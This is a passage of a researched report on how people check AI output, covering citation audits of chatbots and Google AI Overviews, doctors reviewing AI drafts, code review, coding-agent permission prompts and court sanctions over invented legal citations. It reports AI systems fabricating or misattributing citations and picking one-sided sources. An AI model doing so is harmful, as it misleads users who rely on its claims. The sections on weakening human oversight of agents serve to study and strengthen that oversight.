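Other clicks have little to do with checking. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 51% of people who click through from a chatbot said they did so to get more detail, the most common reason. Another 44% wanted to verify the facts and 43% wanted to check the source, according to The Decoder, though people could evidently give more than one reason, and a single click can serve all three. Shoppers also click to buy something, and a reader who opens a page to verify a claim may never find the relevant passage.

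Pew's 1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people check AI summaries. Some of those clicks had other purposes, so the figure probably overstates how often people check a summary through its main citations. But it understates how often they check in any way, perhaps by a lot.

### When not clicking is reasonable

Ignoring the links may be reasonable. Oumi found a 9% error rate in AI Overviews in February 2026. At that rate, the two-minute check in the theory section's example is worthwhile only if an error would do more harm than losing about 44 minutes. Few errors about a celebrity's age or a film's running time would do that much harm.

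Some people describe similar reasoning. Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT's errors. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70–80% when the information had to be correct. Another relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases, but would never trust it on important and complex questions outside their own knowledge. About 11% of participants described adjusting their trust like this. Some uses involve no source to open. One participant had ChatGPT shorten their own texts and could judge the result by reading it.

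Participants in the usability study also read the Overview more carefully when more was at stake. On average, they scrolled through about half of it for health tasks and about a third when looking for a promotional code.

But people also ask Google serious questions. Chapekis and colleagues cite a study in which AI Overviews appeared on 84% of results pages about baby care and pregnancy. None of the published click rates for citations separates serious questions from trivial ones. With an average of 1%, people could be skipping trivial answers and checking some of the serious ones, or skipping almost everything. The 7% click rate in the earlier experiment with health questions suggests the second explanation, though the participants' own health was not at risk.

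The answer itself may also lead readers to misjudge the stakes. If an AI wrongly describes a dangerous symptom as harmless, a reader who believes it will see little reason to spend two minutes checking.

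## Audits of whether cited sources support the claims

Click records show how rarely people open an AI's sources, but not whether those sources support its claims. Researchers can check that without observing readers, by comparing AI answers with the pages they cite. They look for *unsupported claims*, which are statements that the cited source does not back up.

In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found that AI search tools invented links and cited copied versions of news articles, as Fortune (2025) reported. Audits from 2026 suggest that links to real pages that don't contain the claim are now a bigger problem.

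### Scoring 761,495 citations

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset called CiteTrace. The researchers took 11,200 question titles from 28 Stack Exchange communities, which cover subjects such as medicine, law, programming and cooking. In March and April 2026 they put every question to ten AI models from five companies, all with web search. The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations. Software could download the cited page for 63% of these, and after removing unusable cases the researchers scored 761,495 citations.

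An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, compared each citing passage with the page and chose one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of citations | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified | The answer is more certain or more general than the page | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% | No |
| Misattributed | The page has only loosely related material | 6.1% | Yes |
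| Fabricated | The page does not contain the claim | 24.5% | Yes |

The failures add up to 30.6%. The paper's abstract describes these citations as distorting their sources, but in four out of five, the claim was not on the cited page. The total excludes contradictions, which is an odd choice because a reader who found one would have good reason to reject the claim. Including them would raise the rate only to 31.7%.

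Three people also labelled 200 of the citations, and the judge matched their majority view on 90.5%. The disagreements could move the failure rate by several percentage points but could not explain most of it. However, the people used the same five labels, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that the labels match what a reader would accept. For example, GPT-5 calculated in one answer that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 survived, and cited a US government page. The page gave estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which yield 99.4%. The judge labelled the citation "fabricated" because the percentage and GPT-5's comment on it were not on the page.

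The comparison between companies is less reliable, because Seo and colleagues selected the text to check differently for Anthropic. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation marker, so a page could fail because it supported only one of them. For Anthropic, they used a data field called "cited_text". In their example of a faithful Anthropic citation, this text matches the web page word for word. If the field usually holds the page's own words, the judge was checking those words against the same page, and Anthropic's low failure rate (12.9%, against 43.8% for OpenAI) is little evidence of how its models use sources.

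The abstract also attributes 88–96% of the variance in citation quality to the company behind the model, but this figure covers only differences between the models' averages. Which model wrote an answer explains less than 9% of the variation in fidelity between individual citations.

CiteTrace also found that 27.1% of citations were to unsuitable sources. It judged suitability by the subject and the type of publisher, not by the page's content. On medical subjects, for example, every blog, forum and company page fails, while official bodies, research papers and news articles pass. A fitness app's blog failed as a source on exercising after giving blood, even though the answer reported it accurately. The failure rate was 38.3% for pages on medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% for other subjects.

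### One claim in nine

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacks support in the cited sources. Over 40 days in March and April, the researchers entered 55,393 trending queries into Google, and 7,583 of these produced an Overview. An AI model split the Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each one with the pages its Overview cited. Petrova reported the figure in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries aren’t* (November 2026).

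The audit found that 7.0% of the claims appeared on none of the cited pages and 2.7% contradicted a cited page. For another 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other. Together, these groups made up 11.0% of the claims, with the small difference due to rounding. Two people reviewed 100 of the AI's verdicts and overruled only two, both of which had been too generous to Google.

Even so, the true share of unsupported claims may be lower. The software did not read pages on social media and video sites, which supplied 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also failed the check only because the cited page had changed before the software downloaded it. Sports made up half of the queries, so the average may not represent what most people ask about. For health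 queries, about 5% of claims were unsupported.

Much of the gap between 11.0% and CiteTrace's 30.6% comes from how the researchers counted. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any of the cited pages supported it, and an Overview typically cited eight. Seo and colleagues tested each citation separately, so if only one of a sentence's three citations supported it, they recorded two failures. A reader who checked every cited page would therefore find 11.0% of claims unsupported, while one who opened a single link per claim would find a rate closer to 30.6%.

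The systems and questions also differed. In CiteTrace, Google's models failed on 31.9% of citations, but they were answering specialist questions through an interface for programmers. AI Overviews use a custom version of Gemini, and Google shows them only for some searches. It is unclear from the two audits how much of the gap comes from these differences.

The unsupported share is much larger when counting answers instead of individual claims. Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of Overviews. Oumi reported a similar figure, although it used different questions. It found that 56% of correct answers had links that did not fully support them.

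### Checking an answer with ten claims

Suppose one claim in nine is unsupported and the errors are independent. The chance that an answer with ten claims contains at least one unsupported claim is:

1 − (8/9)^10 ≈ 69%

Suppose an answer has ten claims, each with its own link, and exactly one of the citations is bad. A reader who opens one link at random has a 10% chance of finding the bad one, and must open five to have an even chance. At two minutes each, checking all ten takes 20 minutes.

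Unsupported claims cluster in certain Overviews. An Overview contained about 13 claims on average, and if errors were independent, an answer of that length would have a 78% chance of including an unsupported one. Only 58% of Overviews did, partly because some had many unsupported claims. In 2.7% of Overviews, fewer than half the claims had support. Clustering helps people who check only a few claims, since one bad citation is a reason to check the rest of the answer.

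### What a check can and cannot reveal

A reader who opens a cited source may find that it does not contain the claim, but the claim may still be true. In one CiteTrace answer, xAI's Grok correctly described the structure of an image-recognition system but cited a tutorial that left out those details. When the researchers asked how much vitamin A is in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, yet the share of citations that failed ranged from 0% to 100% across the models.

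A failed check is also weaker evidence that a claim is false when failures are common. Suppose five of 100 claims are false, and none of the five has support in its source. If 30 claims fail the check, only one in six of those is false. If 11 fail, nearly half are false. Readers of a system that cites badly will see many false alarms, and they may learn to ignore failed checks or start rejecting correct answers. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people accepted fewer correct answers when they saw an extra paragraph that did not help.

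Checking a claim against its cited source can mislead even when the two match, because the source may be wrong. TechSpot describes how a BBC journalist published a blog post containing false information and later found Google repeating it. Anyone who compared Google's answer with the post would have found that they matched.

AI may also have written the cited source. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It flagged about 16% of the sources, with the highest share for questions about the environment. The count depends on a single detector, but even if Pangram wrongly flagged one in 20 human-written pages, about 12% of the sources would still be AI-written.

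Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that AI-written pages are not necessarily poor. But a reader may take such a page as independent confirmation when it is another model's unchecked output, possibly with the same mistake. Few of these pages carry a label that would warn the reader.

### Evidence chosen by the system under review

An AI that chooses its own sources can leave out those that contradict its claims. If one study supports a claim and five contradict it, an answer that cites only the supporting study will pass a check of its source, and verifying every quotation with software won't reveal the omission. The links Perplexity supplied for Theta's wrong answers were similarly one-sided.

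The sources an AI cites are not necessarily less credible than ordinary search results. Xu and colleagues used credibility scores from 0 to 1 to compare the websites cited in Overviews with the ordinary results on the same page. The cited sites averaged 0.73 and the ordinary results 0.61, largely because half of the ordinary results came from social media and similar sites. But the top three ordinary results, which people are most likely to open, scored slightly higher than the Overview's sources. The scores rate whole websites, so they can't show whether an Overview cites only pages that support its claims.

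Better sources also don't guarantee that the answer reflects them. GPT-5 had the lowest share of unsuitable sources in CiteTrace, at 8.0%, but 42.3% of its citations failed the support test. Seo and colleagues suggest filtering out unsuitable publishers for medical, legal and financial questions, but have not tested this. GPT-5's results suggest that such a filter could leave most unsupported claims in place.

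Models that reason before they answer may use their sources more faithfully, but not consistently. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for its standard model, though it chose unsuitable sources about as often. xAI's reasoning model did no better than its standard one (42.6% against 40.5%).

A company could also run an automated support check before it shows an answer, then remove or mark any claim that fails. The AI Overviews audit used such a checker, so it gives some idea of how well this might work. Reviewers confirmed all 60 of the negative verdicts in their sample, so the checker would rarely remove a supported claim by mistake. They judged two of the 40 positive verdicts too generous. If both of those claims were in fact unsupported, and the same rate held for all the claims that passed, the checker would miss about four unsupported claims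 for every 11 it caught. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the audit did not test whether readers accept fewer errors when a checker has screened the answer. A support check would also approve a claim copied accurately from the BBC journalist's false blog post.

People have to search separately to find evidence that the AI left out. Google's results page offers a limited version of this, since people can scroll past the AI Overview to the ordinary results. About 30% of the websites cited in Overviews did not appear among those results, so Google seems to choose the two sets somewhat differently. But Google chooses both sets, and a widespread false story could appear in each.

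The fact-checker in the Google DeepMind study ran new searches for each claim, and its quotations helped new raters but made little difference to experienced ones. It was built on Gemini, like the chatbot it was checking. A model with the same weaknesses as the first may run similar searches and miss the same evidence, so a second search is most useful when a different system or a person chooses what to look for.

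## Field studies of professionals who review AI work

Many organisations rely on professionals to catch the errors that automated checks miss, such as a doctor who signs an AI-written note or a programmer who approves AI-written code. These professionals know far more about their subject than most of the people in the experiments did, and checking is part of their job. If expertise and duty are enough to make people use the evidence in front of them, professionals should miss few errors.

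### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians answer patients' online messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025; summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Twenty practising primary care doctors each worked through 18 simulated messages with AI drafts, which they could edit before "sending".

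Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average, the doctors missed the error in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least four doctors therefore edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so editing a draft does not necessarily mean a doctor has checked it.

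According to Medical Economics, the child had textbook signs of ketoacidosis, but only five doctors dealt with the problem. The others were trained to recognise the condition and could compare the draft with the patient's message. That comparison would not have exposed the vaccine error, because nothing in a patient's message would show that the advice was out of date.

All 20 doctors had drafts, so the experiment does not show how many would have missed the same warning signs without one. Doctors may also treat real messages differently. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts and that nearly all needed editing. A doctor who ignores most drafts has fewer chances to pass on their errors. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, and if errors are rarer in practice, doctors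 have less reason to expect one.

### Doctors and AI-written visit notes

AI scribes draft visit notes from the audio of a consultation. Doctors have an advantage when they check these notes because they took part in the conversation. In some products, each sentence of the note links to the transcript or recording, so a doctor can compare the draft with the exact words.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. AI models looked for errors in the resulting 565 notes, and a panel of other AI reviewers tried to refute each reported error. The panel confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, but the note described a physical examination of the patient's rash.

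The rate depends heavily on the standard for confirming an error. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the AI reviewers a more lenient instruction and changed nothing else, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Their own figure may be too low, because a doctor on the team looked at nine suspected errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine to be genuine.

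A transcript link could expose the invented examination, since the transcript contains the clinician's remark. Links are less useful for omissions, which the panel confirmed in 15.4% of notes. The rate was similar in a pilot with real patients, which Fox and colleagues report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. The 31 doctors who used an AI scribe found accidental omissions in 18% of the 356 drafts they rated.

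These errors are in drafts that no doctor has corrected yet. If doctors missed errors in notes as often as they did in the drafted replies, about a fifth of signed notes would still contain at least one error. The true share could be much lower, because the doctor remembers the conversation, or higher for notes signed at the end of a long day.

Most clinicians edit their AI-drafted notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared the vocabulary of drafts and final notes for 207 clinicians, and only four accepted their drafts almost unchanged. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits in 200 notes from one Californian health system. Many concerned clinical facts, including 27.3% that involved medication. In one, a clinician changed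 "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. But the researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited, and edits don't show what clinicians overlooked.

Clinicians often edit AI-drafted notes for reasons that have little to do with checking them. The same team interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Seventeen said they edited to keep the record accurate, 25 to meet billing or legal requirements, and 26 to make the note more professional or quicker to read. The interviewers showed everyone examples of typical edits, which may have prompted some of these answers. Some drafts contained serious mistakes, such as one that gave the patient a spouse's transplant history.

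Surveys add little precision. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 16% of those who used AI scribes said they corrected a tenth or less of the documentation, which could mean that they were careless or that their scribes made few mistakes. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use these tools, argues that the published evidence does not establish whether clinicians catch the errors, or even whether they review the notes.

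### How often doctors open the links

Links from a summary to its source are easier to study with medical records, because researchers can give several doctors the same case. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, doctors summarized complex cases using software that linked short overviews to the underlying notes. They opened 252 links in 87 reviews, an average of 2.9 per review. The average was 5.8 for one case and 0.9 for another, so a single opening rate for doctors would be misleading.

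The doctors also spent much of their time in the clinical notes themselves, which a count of links leaves out. They may also have had less reason to doubt the summaries than readers of AI summaries do, since people wrote the summaries by hand in another study of the same software, *Development of a digital tool to support overview in complex patient cases*.

In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested source links in AI summaries of medical records with 46 clinicians. Clicking a sentence in the summary opened the original note at the most similar sentence. The clinicians rated the design 86 out of 100 for ease of use. The results consist of ratings and comments, so they don't show how often clinicians clicked the links or caught errors. One of the researchers works for a company called Abstractive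 Health.

The clinicians liked being able to check only the statements that were important or unexpected, which saves time but misses errors in statements that look routine. The software also chose each source sentence by its similarity to the summary, but similar sentences can contradict each other, as in "The patient has a penicillin allergy" and "The patient has no penicillin allergy."

### Programmers and code changes

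Programmers commonly review each other's code changes before adding them to the product. When an AI agent wrote the code, reviewers can usually see both the agent's summary and the lines it added or removed, which are the evidence for that summary.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. In records from 802 developers, monthly code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median length of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

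| Share of code changes with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes with no human review grew faster than the percentage did, because the company was also making more changes. For every 100 changes it made at first, 11 had no human review. By the end it was making about 310 in the same time, and about 99 had none. Reviewers were commenting on more changes in total, about 65 compared with 39, but they could not keep up with the volume.

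Human review also fell partly because the company began, late in the study, to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers do not seem to have checked code less carefully because an AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the others. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

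Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined about 2,100 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes made with AI. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it probably comes from a small number of prolific people. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

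It is unclear whether less human review let more errors through. Developers at the company did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or many human reviews may never have caught much. But these measures miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. He et al. conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

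The records also can't show how carefully anyone read. A reviewer who approves without comment may have studied every line and found nothing wrong, or may have read only the agent's summary.

### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, such as one that deletes a file. The command is on the screen, so users can read it without opening anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. The company thinks many people approve them by reflex.

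A high approval rate does not prove that developers approve commands without checking them, because most commands are safe. Suppose one command in 200 is dangerous. A careful developer rejects every dangerous command and the 2.5% of safe ones that are unnecessary. A careless developer rejects 3% of commands at random. Both approve about 97% of commands, but the careless developer catches only 3% of the dangerous ones.

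Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. Plans are also easier to disagree with, since a developer may reject a safe plan to ask for a different approach.

Anthropic paid for a test of how often people catch a dangerous command, with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk.

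The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This drop happened within sessions, so it doesn't show how months of using the product affect checking. Long-term users can also turn the requests off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The 97% figure leaves out many of the people who check least. It also leaves out routine commands that careful users have exempted, which should make the remaining requests riskier on average.

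Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so having a person review those commands would have added very little in this test. But the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would also include how many safe commands the testers and the check each block.

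### Academic researchers checking answers

Academics check sources as part of their job and can choose when to do it. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers use chatbots for half an hour on tasks from their own work, then interviewed them. The participants thought aloud as they worked, and did not know at first that the study was about checking.

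Nine researchers said they did not trust chatbots but used them because they were useful. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work. Waiting is sensible if they will discard most of what they read, and it matches the theory that people check when an error would have serious consequences. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that researchers may never get around to checking. Even if they do, they may already have built other ideas on the claim.

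Knowing the subject helped some participants notice errors. One suspected that a summary had merged two items from a list, and another that it had attributed a claim to the wrong source. Participants new to a topic often checked nothing. But familiarity could also reassure people. One participant accepted a suggestion because it named a concept and a scholar she already knew. Six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them anyway, usually because the details seemed unimportant.

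People who tried to check met several obstacles:

- **Missing sources.** Some links led to missing or unrelated pages, and one participant asked three times for sources and received invented ones.
- **Misleading relevance.** Some papers had promising titles but did not address the question, and participants found this out only after opening them.
- **Changed wording.** Searching a paper for the chatbot's phrase often failed because the chatbot had paraphrased. One participant found "mind perception theory" only after dropping the word "theory".
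- **Wrong labels.** One participant rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly called it a systematic review.

Finding that one citation was accurate could also discourage people from checking the next. After confirming one quotation, a participant accepted the next two without checking them, though one accurate citation is weak evidence that the others are accurate.

Most participants used GPT-4o, an older model, and invented references are probably less common now. The problems with relevance and paraphrasing are likely to last longer, because they can occur even when every link works. Better tools may not help if people don't use them, and neither of the two participants who used Google's Gemini tried its double-check feature.

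### Volume, time, expertise and consequences

The larger workload is the most likely explanation for the thinner code review, but the company also adopted AI reviewers and automatic approval during the same period, and the AI models improved. The permission test comes closer to isolating the effect of volume, since testers refused fewer commands after seeing more requests. But testers whose sessions ran to 50 requests may have worked differently from the rest.

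None of these studies varied how much time people had for each item. A doctor who skims a message for five seconds and a doctor who reads it closely but trusts the draft will miss the same error. The first needs more time, while the second might benefit more from seeing the message before the draft. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a record of what each person looked at, as in the life-support experiments.

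The doctors missed errors despite their expertise, but their results don't show how much expertise helps, because no novices reviewed the same drafts. The PaperTrail experiment at NASA also tested only experts. The academics were sometimes experts and sometimes beginners, but each worked on a different task.

The effect of real consequences is the hardest to judge. The detection rates for the drafted replies and the dangerous commands come from simulations in which mistakes harmed nobody. Where mistakes mattered, as in code review and visit notes, nobody knew how many errors the professionals had missed. Lawyers who file invented citations have the expertise and a duty to check, but their cases leave out everyone who caught the problem in time.

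An employer could measure detection rates in real work by adapting the permission test. In that test, the vendor changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did nothing. A hospital could put a known error into a small share of its draft messages and notes, record whether the doctor corrects it, and block the draft until someone removes the error.

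## Legal cases and rules on who answers for unchecked output

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the law supports its arguments. The filing cites past cases by name, volume and page, so both sides and the judge can look them up. Yet lawyers have repeatedly filed AI-written briefs citing cases that don't exist, even though the citations are easy to check and it is clear who has to check them.

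### From fake cases to false quotations

The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, where a brief written with ChatGPT cited seven nonexistent cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), appeals judge Jennifer Elrod writes that the citation for one of them led to a different case. The two lawyers in *Mata* kept defending the cases after the opposing side pointed out that they did not exist. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty.

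More recent briefs often cite real cases for points those cases don't support. The Delaware judge Lori Will describes one such brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026). The plaintiffs filed it on 22 January, after their lawyer had revised it with an AI tool. Five days later, their opponents told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day, but he had only deleted quotation marks and left the false statements in place. The corrected brief still cited a 2002 case for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries, although the case was about spending company money for personal benefit.

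The lawyer knew about AI's weaknesses. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal (Brinsa, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, 2026). Will held that a lawyer cannot delegate this duty. In November the court fined him $2,500 and did not penalise the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026).

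In *Fletcher*, the judges themselves listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a lawyer's reply brief. One of the misstatements described a ruling that upheld sanctions as having reversed them. A reply brief is usually the last one in an appeal, so the other side has little chance to answer it. The judges raised the errors about three months after she filed it. They fined her $2,500 and said they would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid about using AI.

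In June 2025, a judge in another case found that she had acted recklessly, and she swore that her firm was reinforcing its standards of diligence. She filed the faulty brief about three months later.

### Are these filings becoming rarer?

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

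Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database had about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it had 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The other 939 were from earlier years, so he must have added about 227 of them after 2025 ended, raising the total for those years by 32%. The third-quarter count would have to rise by only 23% to match the first quarter's current figure. Decisions also come months after the filings they concern, so the latest counts are weak evidence of what lawyers are filing now.

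The evidence on whether newer models cite cases more accurately is mixed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT. Early versions invented or garbled about 25% of their citations. The best version from mid-2024 did so for only 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did so for 6.57%. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, which leaves more to check. The experiment did not include ChatGPT models from 2026, which may do better.

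If AI tools invent fewer cases, fewer invented cases will reach the courts, even if lawyers never look any up. So even a real decline would not show that lawyers check more.

The database also can't show how often lawyers fail to check. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in filings. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers checked and corrected before filing, or how many contain errors that no one has noticed. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October. If those came from 10,000 AI-assisted filings, the failure rate would be about 6%, but if they came from a million, it would be about 0.06%.

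The legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases from the database in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms may have less time and fewer people to check filings, but without their share of all AI-assisted filings, the figure does not show whether they are more careless than larger firms.

### Why opponents look and signers don't

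Litigation is a good setting for relying on a few checkers, because opponents have a strong motive to look up each other's citations. A fake citation can discredit the whole brief, and finding one can also earn them money. Bloomberg Government describes an Illinois case in which a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm, which had discovered their fake citations.

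Scientific references are also easy to look up, but authors seldom have an opponent who would gain by checking. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Nobody has audited court filings on this scale, so it is unclear how much better courts are at catching invented references.

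However, opposing lawyers cannot be relied on to catch each other's errors. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, described in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, both sides filed citations that AI had invented. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

The lawyers who signed these briefs had less to gain from checking them. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a payment, with a median of $3,000. If checking a brief takes two hours and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the fine alone justifies the check only when skipping it leads to a $3,000 fine at least one time in five. Lawyers can also lose their reputation, their client's case or, for a time, their right to practise in a court. In June, a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers for six months because they had not vetted citations supplied by unlicensed brief writers, according to *9th Circ. Suspends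 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* (Varona, 2026). But a lawyer who believes that a colleague has already checked, or who never doubts the AI, won't weigh these risks.

Some proposed rules would spell out the duty to check. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a proposed California rule that would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and a Texas proposal under which signers would state that their citations and quotations are not fabricated. Elrod's court considered requiring a certificate that a person had checked any AI-written text, but decided that existing rules were enough. A certificate might remind some people to check, but the lawyers in *Mata*, *Leiske* and *Fletcher* had already signed their briefs, and a certificate is just as easy to sign without checking.

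### What the EU requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act also relies on a responsible person for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. The high-risk list includes tools that help judges research the law, but not those that only help lawyers draft briefs.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

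The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and set these duties to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. With or without the delay, regulators have had at most four months to enforce Article 14, which is too little time to establish what they will accept as effective oversight.

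The Act doesn't say what share of errors overseers must catch, and being aware of automation bias may not be enough to catch them. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, crews who had learned about the errors this bias causes still followed many of the aid's wrong instructions. The strictest rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is more specific than requiring awareness, but the second person adds little if both tend to trust the system's match.

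### Blame without much control

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules like these can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that people generally cannot do what the policies ask, such as recognising when an algorithm's prediction is wrong. He says the policies still make flawed systems seem safe to adopt, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when the systems do harm. Green would require an agency to show beforehand that the algorithm is appropriate and that its proposed oversight works, and then submit this evidence to public review.

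The first point is weaker for legal citations than for many of the predictions Green discusses, because a lawyer can look up a case, while a judge has no way to look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. The lawyers in *Leiske* and *Fletcher* could have found their errors by reading the cases they cited. Green's second point still applies, because a firm can tell clients that a lawyer reviews all AI output without knowing whether the review catches errors.

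In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. An indicator made a valve appear closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators needed raw evidence of the valve's position.

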